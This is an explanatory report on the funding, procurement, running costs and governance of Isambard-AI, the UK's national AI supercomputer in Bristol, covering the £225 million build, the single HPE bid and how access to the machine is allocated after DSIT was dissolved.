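# The funding and governance of Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer

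## What is Isambard-AI, and how did the government come to spend £225 million on it?

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, funded by the UK government and used by researchers, companies and public bodies for work on artificial intelligence. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic when an AI model trains or runs. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, built it inside a prefabricated data centre in a car park at the National Composites Centre, an engineering research centre on a science park at the edge of Bristol. Official service began in July 2025, when ministers announced in the government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* that the country's most powerful supercomputer was coming online.

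*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a technical paper from the Bristol team behind the machine, puts the computer's speed at over 21 exaflops (21 billion billion calculations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarse but suits the training of language models. The machine reaches about 250 petaflops, roughly a hundredth of that speed, in the 64-bit arithmetic used for conventional scientific simulation. The UK's largest earlier GPU systems had a few hundred older chips each. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers, in November 2025 and had fallen to 15th a year later, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

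Isambard-AI is the larger part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a programme that the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) defines as a suite of supercomputers for researchers, academia and industry. The other original machine is Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. The money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government dissolved in July 2026; the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST, or BIST) is now responsible for science. DSIT's grant passed through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money. UKRI's seven research councils, each with its own field, include the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC). The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs the machine, and the University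 of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes the centre as the unit that delivers Isambard-AI.

### The review and the £900 million

The idea of an AI Research Resource comes from the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), the work of a five-person panel chaired by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google. "Compute" means processing power at scale. The panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the top 25. It made ten recommendations. One was to build an exascale computer, a general scientific machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. Another was to create an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips by the summer of 2023, a few months after the review was published.

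The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, took up both in the Budget of 15 March 2023. The next day, DSIT put the sum at "around £900 million" for the exascale computer and the AI Research Resource together, without dividing it between them (UK government (2023), *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*). A week after the Budget, the minister George Freeman told Parliament that the investment would be "in the region of" £900 million and subject to approval of a business case (Freeman (2023), in *ICT*). The chemist Peter Coveney and a co-author complained at the time that they could not tell whether the government planned a separate AI project or simply meant that an exascale machine full of GPUs would be good for AI (Coveney, in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*).

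### How Bristol became the host

Most of the public account of how Bristol was chosen comes from Bristol itself. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, supercomputer operators around the country were asked at the start of July 2023 whether they could provide the space, power and support for a large new AI facility within twelve months, which is very fast for a machine of this kind. Bristol could say yes because it was already buying Isambard 3, a smaller supercomputer without GPUs that was to stand in a prefabricated data centre at the same science park. While preparing for Isambard 3, the university had established that the site could supply up to 5 megawatts.

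Bristol proposed a machine of 3,000 GPUs in mid-July, the review's minimum. DSIT arranged a first call on 18 August. After a few weeks of talks, the department asked the team to design the largest system that 5 megawatts would support. HPE and Nvidia eventually fitted 5,448 chips within that limit, 82 per cent more than Bristol had offered. The team attributes the growth to the government's request, which would mean that the electricity supply, rather than a budget, determined the machine's size.

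Ministers announced the decision on 13 September 2023 in the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*. They named no other candidate sites and gave no selection criteria, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether another site could have done the job as quickly or for less. They also didn't give a price for the machine.

### One bid, in two weeks

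The University of Bristol, not DSIT, bought Isambard-AI. The fullest record of the purchase is the university's contract notice of 10 November 2023, *Isambard AI* (2023). A DSIT minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a written answer in June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the department held no central information on the procurement dates of individual chips.

The university used a framework agreement maintained by the Southern Universities Purchasing Consortium. Such an agreement is a standing list of suppliers who have already competed for a place on it, so a public body can approach them without advertising again. On 13 September, the day of the ministers' announcement, the university sent a request for proposals to every supplier on the relevant part of the list, with a deadline of 5pm on 27 September. Only HPE, which was also the supplier of Isambard 3, responded. The university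 finished its evaluation on 2 October, sent out its decision on 18 October and waited voluntarily until the end of the month to allow for objections.

The contract is worth £175,875,000 before VAT. It covers the main system and a smaller early-access one, networking, storage, software, security monitoring and the prefabricated data centre. It also covers five years of service and the eventual decommissioning of the machine, so the build cost already includes some upkeep. The total comes to about £32,000 per chip, including everything else the contract covers.

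Technical capability carried 80 per cent of the marks for quality, with contract management and sustainability at 10 per cent each. The entry for price is just "80/20", which doesn't show whether price counted for 80 per cent or 20 per cent. The university also ticked "yes" to a standard question about European Union funding, apparently by mistake, since every other account attributes the money to the British government.

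The university argued that it had spent the £176 million through a compliant route, because the consortium had advertised the framework publicly in 2021. But HPE's was the only bid, so the university had no other price to compare it with, and two weeks is little time for a company without an existing presence on the site to design a machine of this size. Nothing in the notice suggests that the university overpaid, but the notice doesn't contain enough information to tell.

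The team was in a hurry because DSIT's grant had milestones that required the first phase to be live by the end of March 2024. They nearly met that deadline. The prefabricated unit arrived on 11 March and 168 chips were running factory tests on the 26th, with the first users due that summer. The other 5,280 chips took much longer. Ministers had promised the whole machine for summer 2024, and in April 2024 the team expected it to be in production by the end of that year. It officially started in July 2025, but two months later an STFC manager's slides (Rooke (2025), in *STFC DRI Overview*) still listed the second phase as "in testing".

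### From £100 million to £300 million

The price of Isambard-AI became public on 1 November 2023, the first day of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, put the investment in AIRR at £300 million, "up from £100 million announced in March 2023", including £225 million for Isambard-AI. The recipients also described the money as part of a £300 million package, in the University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) and HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023).

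The earlier figure of £100 million is often repeated but hard to trace. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* attributes it to the Spring Budget, but neither DSIT's release the day after that Budget nor Freeman's answer a week later gives a separate sum for AIRR. The figure therefore rests on what two public bodies wrote in November, when it made the increase look large. It is probably right, because the government later priced the exascale computer at £800 million, which leaves £100 million of the Budget's £900 million.

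The government gave a thin official reason for tripling the money, which was "to further boost UK AI capabilities". The rest of the release focused on safety. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of the most advanced models, was to have priority on the machines, and Donelan presented the spending as a way to give researchers the tools to understand how such models work. She did not mention that the Bristol machine had nearly doubled in size since July.

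That growth, with the addition of Dawn, looks like the better explanation. At the average price in HPE's contract, 3,000 chips would have cost about £97 million before VAT, close to the original £100 million. This estimate is rough, because a smaller machine would not have been cheaper in exact proportion, and no official has published such a calculation. But the dates also support this explanation. HPE had submitted its bid by 27 September, and the resulting contract was worth far more than AIRR's entire publicly known budget at the time. The university could hardly have gone ahead without some assurance from DSIT that more money was coming, so officials had presumably agreed the increase weeks before Donelan announced it.

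### The £500 million that Labour withdrew

Three weeks after the summit, the Chancellor promised a further £500 million over two years to expand AIRR, partly so that start-ups and smaller companies could use it (UK government, *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement*, 2023).

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and dropped the plan in August. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*, a Press Association report, lists the cuts as £500 million for AIRR and £800 million for the exascale computer, which the Conservatives had meant for Edinburgh. DSIT told ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* that it faced "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". In November, the new Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not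 exist in the first place", because his predecessors had never allocated money to it (Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024)). The Conservatives' science spokesman, Andrew Griffith, had already rejected the claim of unfunded promises in August, saying that officials had expected the department to underspend its budget that year. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a department can have money left over in one year and still have no provision for a project that runs over several.

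Isambard-AI kept its funding, as DSIT said in August 2024 that the existing £300 million for AIRR was in place, had already been distributed and would continue as planned. In a written answer in the Lords that September, *Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance (2024) repeated the commitment to bring the Bristol and Cambridge machines online. The programme lost its next expansion, but in 2025 the government promised another, with more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030, and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer. Neither sum is part of the cost of building Isambard-AI.

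### Four totals

Official sources give at least four figures for the cost of Isambard-AI. The one not yet mentioned is £250 million, which UK SBS (2025), a purchasing service for public research bodies, gave in a notice for the contract to evaluate AIRR.

| Total | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| £225 million | Isambard-AI alone | UK government, University of Bristol and HPE, November 2023 |
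| £250 million | The AIRR programme, made up of investments in the Bristol and Cambridge machines | UK SBS, February 2025; Salmon, November 2026 |
| £300 million | The first phase of AIRR, including both machines | UK government and UKRI, November 2023; DSIT again in August 2024 |
| £900 million | The exascale computer and AIRR together, as planned in March 2023 | UK government, March 2023 |

Most of the £900 million that ministers linked to Isambard-AI was meant for a separate exascale computer. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer in the Lords that October, explained that the money was for an exascale computer and an AI Research Resource, and that the commitment had "led to" investment in Isambard-AI. Earlier statements made it easy to mistake the full sum for Isambard-AI's price. When ministers announced Bristol as host, they wrote that the £900 million backed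 "plans for the supercomputer", and the University of Bristol used nearly the same words that day. The IET's *One of Europe’s fastest supercomputers to be built in Bristol* repeated the phrase without mentioning the exascale machine. In March, before Bristol was involved, Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* had opened with the whole sum going towards one new computer.

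The £225 million may not have come entirely from the £900 million. If the Budget had set aside £800 million for Edinburgh and £100 million for AIRR, the extra £200 million of November 2023 was new money. That would fit the Treasury's figure for total planned investment in compute after the Autumn Statement, which Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported as "more than £1.5 billion". The original £900 million and the new £500 million make only £1.4 billion, but adding the £200 million gives £1.6 billion. None of these documents shows how the total was calculated, so this explanation remains a guess.

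The documents don't explain the gap between £250 million and £300 million either. Both figures cover the same two machines, and public bodies used both within about six months of each other. The larger figure may include items that the evaluation left out, such as the software layer meant to link Bristol with Cambridge, or the programme may have cost less than its announced budget. If £225 million went to Bristol, a total of £250 million leaves about £25 million for Dawn, while a total of £300 million leaves £75 million for Dawn and everything else.

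The figure "300 million" also appears in two other senses. The $300 million in Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026) is the £225 million converted to dollars. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of the hardware, its housing and plant at over £200 million, and the cost of Isambard-AI alone at over £300 million once they include electricity and staff for the five or six years they expect it to run.

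Their hardware figure is consistent with the HPE contract. With VAT at 20 per cent, the contract's £175.9 million becomes £211 million, which would leave about £14 million of the £225 million for everything else. There is no record of whether the university had to pay the VAT in full. In January 2026 the University of Bristol (2026) also awarded Dell an £11.6 million contract, running to the end of 2030, for data storage to serve both Isambard-AI and Isambard 3.

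## Who pays to run it, and what happens when that money ends?

The government paid to build Isambard-AI and also pays to run it. Electricity makes up most of the running costs, followed by the support team's wages, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues. These costs continue for as long as the computer is on, so if a funder budgets only for hardware, the operator may not be able to afford to use it.

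The usual figure for running costs is £75 million over five years, or £15 million a year. It comes from TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*, a trade press report on the July 2025 launch, which said the government was paying this on top of the £225 million build cost. A companion article, *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*, gave the figure as "roughly" £75 million. The UK government didn't mention running costs in its own release that day.

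### One grant for building and running

The best official evidence is *Schedule 4*, a description of the grant that the University of Bristol has published online with its access terms. According to this document, the grant runs for 75 months, from October 2023 to December 2029, and the Treasury funds it through UKRI. It pays for hardware, software, installation and site preparation, as well as operating expenses, "including utilities, security and manpower", so the university doesn't need a second grant for electricity. Governments usually budget separately for capital and day-to-day spending, but the National Audit Office has noted that all UKRI spending counts as capital, which may be why one grant can cover both.

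The published description confirms who pays, but it leaves out the grant's value, so it doesn't confirm the £75 million. A rough calculation suggests that the figure is plausible. At its limit of 5 megawatts, the site would use 43.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about £8.8 million and leave around £6 million for staff, security and everything else. At 30p, electricity would cost £13 million, and what remained would barely cover the other costs. According to the University of Bristol's figures, cooling adds only about 6 per cent to the computer's own energy use, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for traditional air-cooled machines. Maintenance shouldn't add much either, since HPE's contract already includes five years of service.

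McIntosh-Smith, the director of BriCS, implies a slightly higher figure than TechFinitive's. In *Building Isambard-AI*, he puts the build at £211 million, in line with HPE's contract once VAT is added. He gives a "total running cost" of over £300 million over five or six years, and an overall cost of about a third of a billion pounds. These figures are consistent only if the £300 million includes the build. Running costs would then be between £90 million and £120 million, or roughly £15 million to £24 million a year, which puts TechFinitive's figure at the low end.

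### Inside or outside the £300 million?

The £225 million and the £75 million add up to £300 million, the same amount the government announced for the first phase of AIRR in November 2023. This is probably a coincidence, because the AIRR package also paid for Dawn, as the government notice *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (June 2025) confirms.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of building and running Isambard-AI alone at over £300 million, more than the whole package. If they are right, at least some of the money for running it comes from outside the package. The £225 million could also cover little of the running cost, because only about £14 million is left after HPE's contract and VAT.

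No official statement makes clear whether the government's investment in Isambard-AI covers its running costs. Slides that STFC published in 2023 give "over £300M investment in total" in a line about both Isambard-AI and AIRR, so the sum could refer to either. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, guidance for applicants updated in October 2026, UKRI expects the government to have invested over £350 million by 2030 in Isambard-AI and Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge. That would be consistent with £300 million for Isambard-AI and £50 million or more for Zenith, but UKRI doesn't specify whether the total includes running costs.

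### What the university contributes and risks

The University of Bristol has no published cash contribution, but it provides the site, employs the staff and is accountable for the money. In return it gets a share of the machine's time, which Williams (2025) puts at 5 per cent in *The Isambards*, a talk to research software engineers. That is about 2.4 million GPU hours a year (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor).

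The financial risks are harder to estimate. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* make the university accountable for managing the grant's finances properly, even when someone else does the work, and "wholly responsible" for the staff. The grant covers "all agreed direct and indirect costs", which leaves open who pays if electricity costs more than agreed. At a constant 5 megawatts, every extra 5p per kilowatt-hour adds £2.2 million a year to the bill. If the grant ended without a replacement, the university would still employ the people who run the machine.

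The University of Bristol's audit committee recorded that separating Isambard-AI from the main network had reduced the university's exposure to cyberattacks, another possible risk of hosting a national computer.

### Who pays to use it

Users don't pay for time on Isambard-AI. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that researchers and businesses could use the AIRR machines "for free", and in February listed scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small and medium-sized companies among those who could. The original grant terms ruled out commercial use, but according to Olson, companies now get roughly a quarter of Isambard-AI's time for research and development.

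A company awarded computer time still has to pay for the rest of its project. To comply with subsidy law, UKRI limits the share of a project's eligible costs that the award can cover. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the limit is 70 per cent for a small company, 60 per cent for a medium-sized one and 50 per cent for a large one. For experimental development, the limits are 45, 35 and 25 per cent. Academic organisations are exempt.

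Officials can apply these limits only if they put a price on a GPU hour. UKRI's guidance doesn't give one, and neither does the *AI open access call* (2026), a competition for larger awards that applied the same limits to small and medium-sized companies.

McIntosh-Smith told Olson that charging a fee would displace some socially valuable projects. Olson also cites a May 2026 survey in which 87 per cent of users said they were doing work they couldn't have done without free access. Users have an interest in saying so, but the claim is easier to believe once you put a price on the awards.

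### What a GPU hour costs

If all 5,448 chips ran all year, they would supply about 47.7 million GPU hours. Dividing £15 million by that number gives a running cost of about 31p per GPU hour. Spreading the £225 million build cost evenly over five years adds about 94p, for a total of nearly £1.26.

In practice some hours go unused. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity. Each hour used would cost £1.40 at 90 per cent and £1.57 at 80 per cent.

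The 2026 call offered projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours each, from a total of up to 8 million, so an award of one million hours is large but realistic. That equals 114 chips running continuously for a year. If Isambard-AI were fully used, the award would cost the public about £1.26 million, including £310,000 in running costs. At 80 per cent use, it would cost £1.57 million. The table shows the cost of other awards, calculated the same way, including those from UKRI's Gateway route, which is open to first-time users.

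| Award | GPU hours | Running costs, full use | Running and build costs, full use | Running and build costs, 90% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway maximum | 10,000 | £3,100 | £12,600 | £14,000 |
| Smallest in the 2026 call | 50,000 | £16,000 | £63,000 | £70,000 |
| Worked example | 1 million | £310,000 | £1.26 million | £1.40 million |
| Largest in the 2026 call | 1.4 million | £440,000 | £1.76 million | £1.96 million |
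| Whole budget of the 2026 call | 8 million | £2.5 million | £10.1 million | £11.2 million |

If officials also priced an hour at £1.26, a small company with a million hours would need other project costs of about £540,000 for industrial research, or about £1.54 million for experimental development.

This estimate assumes that the £75 million figure is right and that the machine is worth nothing after five years. It leaves out the university's contribution and the separate storage contract with Dell. A sixth year at the same running cost would lower the average cost to about £1.10 an hour.

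### After 2029

The grant pays for five years of operation after final acceptance of the machine. The university and its funders expected acceptance in December 2024, so the grant ends in December 2029. But the full machine didn't launch until July 2025, and five years from then is July 2030. The grant allows a one-year extension, which would cover the difference. The university seems to be planning for something like this, since its storage contract with Dell runs to the end of 2030.

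Beyond that, there is plenty of money for AIRR but none earmarked for Isambard-AI. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published on the day of the launch, set aside over £1 billion, out of up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, to expand AIRR twentyfold, from 21 to 420 exaflops of AI computing. Narayan repeated the commitment in March 2026. None of the roadmap's ten actions sets aside money to keep Isambard-AI running.

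The expansion budget doesn't look large enough to cover old machines as well. Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 21 exaflops, so another 399 exaflops at the same price would cost over £4 billion. DSIT must have been counting on the price of computing power falling to about a quarter of that level.

DSIT warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It made a general promise of a "multi-year funding model" with regular replacement to prevent future "cliff-edges". This should help Bristol if it wants a new machine, but it doesn't commit anyone to paying for the old one.

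Keeping Isambard-AI on would be affordable. It would cost £15 million a year, about 5 per cent of the more than £300 million that DSIT expected its investment to reach in 2029. Because the machine is already built and paid for, each extra GPU-hour would cost only about 31p, or somewhat more once the university had to buy new support from HPE. The main argument against keeping it on is that newer chips might do the same work with much less electricity.

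So far, the government has put new money into other machines and services. In January 2026 Narayan announced a £250 million procurement for AIRR's next phase, separate from the £250 million that officials say the first phase cost. That summer, the *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 per project to spend with commercial cloud providers. DSIT also wanted private partners to design, build and potentially operate future systems.

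The Dawn supercomputer at Cambridge is a precedent for replacement. In October 2026, UKRI removed Dawn from its Gateway guidance and added Zenith, although Dawn had been due to enter full production only in 2024.

### A successor in the field opposite

Isambard-AI's creators want funding for a bigger machine. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who visited the site, reported in December 2026 that they hoped to build it in the green field opposite, where they had secured access to ten times as much electrical power. She didn't report any funding award, and UKRI's October guidance lists only Isambard-AI and Zenith as AIRR clusters.

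The team argues that demand far exceeds supply. For some projects, applicants have asked for ten times as much computing time as is available. But people tend to ask for more of something when it's free, so requests alone are weak evidence of need.

Salmon describes two studies of demand that DBIST has published. London Economics, a consultancy, found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to reach that limit as Sovereign AI, the government-backed investment fund, awarded time to start-ups. Technopolis, another consultancy, forecast that British demand would grow from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lower starting figure is almost 700 times what Isambard-AI can supply, and much of the work runs on private clusters and commercial clouds, so the forecast is little help in deciding how large a public machine in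 Bristol should be.

A successor would also need a far larger running budget. Ten times the present power supply is about 50 megawatts, and using all of it would cost about £88 million a year at 20p per kilowatt-hour. That is more than the £75 million reported for running Isambard-AI for five years.

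## Who decides how Isambard-AI is used, now that DSIT is gone?

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, but other bodies decide who gets most of its time. A "delivery team" of officials from UKRI and DBIST judges most outside applications. The Sovereign AI fund picks start-ups through its own scheme, and the university awards a 5 per cent share to its own staff. DBIST seems to have taken over DSIT's role in these decisions in July 2026, although the government doesn't appear to have announced it.

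### How it worked under DSIT

Broadly, DSIT set the policy and supplied the money, UKRI passed the money on and managed access, and the University of Bristol operated the machine. The grant description the university published refers to an agreement of 23 October 2023 between UKRI and a "Sponsor Body", almost certainly DSIT.

Williams and Alam (2024), two members of the Bristol team, described the procedure in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, their slides for a workshop the following April. UKRI managed access and could set priorities at its discretion. When UKRI and DSIT approved a project, they gave it an ID. The Bristol team checked the ID and opened an account with a fixed quota of hours, which the project's leader could share with colleagues. BriCS still "is not permitted to grant or extend" these awards, according to its *Applying for Access*, so researchers who run out of hours have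 to go back to whoever awarded them.

As well as setting policy, DSIT helped assess applications. In November 2025, UKRI described a joint UKRI/DSIT team that assessed applications for small awards. For a larger competition, AI for Science, DSIT's *AI for Science priority research call for compute privacy notice* made the department legally responsible for applicants' personal data, which it used to "assess your application". Williams (2025), in *The Isambard supercomputers*, told research software engineers that DSIT allocated most of the machine. Under a convention called the Haldane principle, British ministers leave the judging of individual research proposals to researchers. DSIT was therefore more closely involved than a department usually is, though there is no sign that ministers themselves chose projects.

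### STFC's grant, not EPSRC's

The Isambard-AI grant is STFC's, though people often name EPSRC as the research council behind the machine. The best evidence is the acknowledgement that users must print in their papers, set out in BriCS's *Acknowledgements*. It credits DSIT, via UKRI, and STFC, and gives the grant number ST/AIRR/I-A-I/1023. The last four digits probably stand for October 2023, when the grant began.

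EPSRC funded Isambard 3, whose users have to cite an EPSRC grant instead. The two machines are easy to confuse because they share a name and an operator, and the first phase of Isambard-AI was officially an expansion of Isambard 3.

The acknowledgement is a less useful guide to who is in charge today. A cosmology paper from November 2026, *A Cross-Domain Simulator and Benchmark for Uncertainty Quantification in Global 21-cm Inference*, still credits DSIT four months after the department was abolished, because BriCS hasn't changed the required wording. STFC's role in choosing users seems small. Williams and Alam listed it with DSIT and UKRI among the bodies that could approve users, but the current application guidance mentions only UKRI and DBIST.

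### What moved in July 2026

The government announced DSIT's break-up on 22 July 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Department for Business and Trade became DBIST and took on science and innovation. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The culture department took over telecoms and online safety.

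The fact sheet doesn't mention AIRR, UKRI or Sovereign AI. AIRR could have been grouped with either science or AI, since it is both scientific infrastructure and one of the main instruments of the government's AI strategy. DSIT's break-up prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the new administration was under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

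Kanishka Narayan is now a minister in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed him as Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both departments when she wrote to him in September (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). He provides some continuity, having answered MPs' questions about AIRR when he was at DSIT, but his double post doesn't settle which department is responsible for the programme.

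DBIST now appears to decide how Isambard-AI is used. Its officials have replaced DSIT's in the delivery team, and UKRI now shares applications with DBIST so that DBIST can help assess them. BriCS directs most applicants to calls published by "DBIST/UKRI". DBIST also published the evaluation of AIRR in November 2026, as the programme's sponsor normally would, but it may have inherited the contract from DSIT. Its place in the delivery team is stronger evidence, because it gives DBIST a say in awards.

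The Cabinet Office may also have a say in how Isambard-AI is used, through Sovereign AI. In August it was the lead publisher of *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), issued jointly with the business department and Narayan. In November it led on *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026), about an award to Potential Sciences. Press releases are weak evidence of who controls a budget, but most likely DBIST sponsors AIRR while the Cabinet Office leads on the fund that awards some of AIRR's computing time.

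### Routes to the machine

| Route | Who may apply | GPU hours per project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies, charities and public bodies | Up to 10,000 in three months | UKRI and DBIST |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | UKRI and DBIST |
| Innovator (closed) | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 in six months | UKRI and DSIT, after peer review |
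| AI open access (closed) | Researchers and AI developers in universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million in six or 12 months | UKRI and DBIST, after peer review |
| Sovereign AI (round closed) | UK AI start-ups | Up to 1 million | Sovereign AI |
| University of Bristol | The university's permanent academic staff | Considerably less than Gateway | University of Bristol |

**Gateway** is for newcomers and for people who want to test their code before asking for more. One member of the delivery team reviews each application. In November 2025 the team asked only whether a project was in scope, whether access would add value and whether anyone had raised compliance concerns. Applicants now have to explain what is new about their use of AI, what they expect to produce, who will benefit, and how the project supports the government's industrial strategy, its "missions" or another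 policy priority. UKRI probably made the change in February 2026, when it revised that part of the guidance.

Every fortnight the team sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, with priority for people who haven't used AIRR before. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in that tier, the team chooses partly at random, and it can do the same in the middle tier. Random selection is defensible for awards this small, because ranking dozens of similar projects precisely would take officials a lot of time and might not lead to better choices.

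**Rapid Access** is for companies developing AI products that aren't yet on the market. The delivery team reviews applications weekly and aims to give successful companies access within two weeks. UKRI still uses the three simpler questions here, so a small company can get twice as many hours as a Gateway applicant without showing that its project supports government policy, though it must stay within the subsidy limits. On both routes, a project that has used over 90 per cent of its hours can ask once for another 50 per cent.

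### Larger awards

For bigger projects, UKRI has turned to distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's applications. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes a trial of this method in the Innovator competition, which had 2 million GPU hours to award across the Bristol and Cambridge machines. That was enough for 13 projects at the maximum size or 40 at the minimum. UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. Those who hadn't would have to spend the first month proving their plans were feasible before getting the rest of their hours.

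The *AI for Science* competition was for larger projects in the government's priority fields. It offered each project between 200,000 and 1 million hours, from a total of 8 million across the two machines, according to UKRI. The later *AI open access call*, in summer 2026, covered the subjects of both competitions, including fusion, medical research, materials and quantum technology. All the hours it offered were on Isambard-AI, and they came to about 17 per cent of what the machine can supply in a year.

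Each applicant to the open access call had to score up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI divided the reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down someone else, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. Having applicants review each other is also quicker than recruiting outside experts. But applicants may be poor judges of work far from their own field, particularly when a call covers both fusion and drug discovery.

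Reviewers considered the project's fit with the priority areas, its ambition and the credibility of its promised results, along with the applicant's experience with GPUs, need for more of them and plans for handling ethical questions. As with Gateway, officials then sorted the applications into tiers, could choose partly at random, and made the final decision. Applications closed on 17 July 2026, five days before the government announced the end of DSIT, so officials from DBIST and UKRI presumably made that decision.

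Even after a project wins an award, UKRI and DBIST can pause it to make room for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible, but the call guidance doesn't define an urgent requirement or offer an appeal.

### Sovereign AI's share

Sovereign AI began its involvement with Isambard-AI by giving time to academics. In June 2025 the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* invited researchers in universities and public bodies to apply within a week, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. The fund has since turned to start-ups. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* sets out four criteria:

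- strategic relevance to the UK's capabilities
- a way for the company to grow
- technical quality and research ambition
- a material need for computing power.

Companies must do substantive AI research and development in the UK and pass due diligence checks. The fund doesn't identify the people who make the decision or mention an independent panel like the one it used in 2025.

The first start-ups to get computing time included Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, and Cosine, which makes a coding assistant. They were among six that received it when the fund announced its first equity investment, in a seventh company, Callosum (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). Potential Sciences later received both money and computing time. When the fund provides both, it has a financial interest in a company to which it is giving a public resource.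 Taxpayers could benefit, since they share in any profit, but it's also a reason to ask who decides and how they treat companies in which the fund has no stake.

Demand is far greater than the fund can meet. In its first three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average request was about 335,000 hours, and the total was 40 per cent more than Isambard-AI's full capacity for a year. The fund responded by doubling the time available to start-ups, but didn't give the number of hours before or after.

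This use of the machine seems to conflict with the contract that users accept. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* still prohibit "any commercial use" and research for "private or commercial consumption or gain", and they require users to share useful results with the public. Yet Rapid Access exists to help companies develop products, and Sovereign AI wants its start-ups to "compete globally". Officials may regard research before a product launch as non-commercial, which would fit the categories they use for subsidy control. They may also have agreed different terms with some companies. On a plain reading, though, the published contract may not allow much of what the start-ups want to do. The university could resolve this by revising the contract.

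### The AI Security Institute's share

Ministers promised priority on the machines to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Williams and Alam's slides from April 2024 list shares for the institute, the university and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands, but don't give the size of each share.

BriCS's current list of bodies that allocate time doesn't include the institute, but the institute may still have its share. The list is for outside applicants, who couldn't use time reserved for a government team. If the share still exists, an institute in the Cabinet Office is using a machine that DBIST probably sponsors. No public document seems to give the size of the share or identify who would settle a dispute between the two departments.

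The university's terms allow Isambard-AI to process only material classed as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three classification levels, so no one may use it for secret work. Users can process the more sensitive material within that level if they add their own controls.

### No published board

A public programme of this size would normally have a board and a senior responsible owner, the official personally accountable for its delivery. Neither seems to be public for AIRR. DSIT published appointment letters for the owners of some other programmes, such as GOV.UK One Login, but only for those in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the government's biggest and riskiest projects. AIRR may have had an owner without being on that list.

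The UK government's page for the programme lists nine partners, five of them hardware companies, but no board, steering group or responsible department. Based on the access rules, the companies don't appear to have a vote on who uses the machine.

The grant terms are no more specific. In the excerpt published by the University of Bristol, the university and its funder "acknowledge the requirement for oversight" and expect oversight needs to develop as the project progresses. The clause doesn't require a board, though one may well have been set up since.

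### What the university must do

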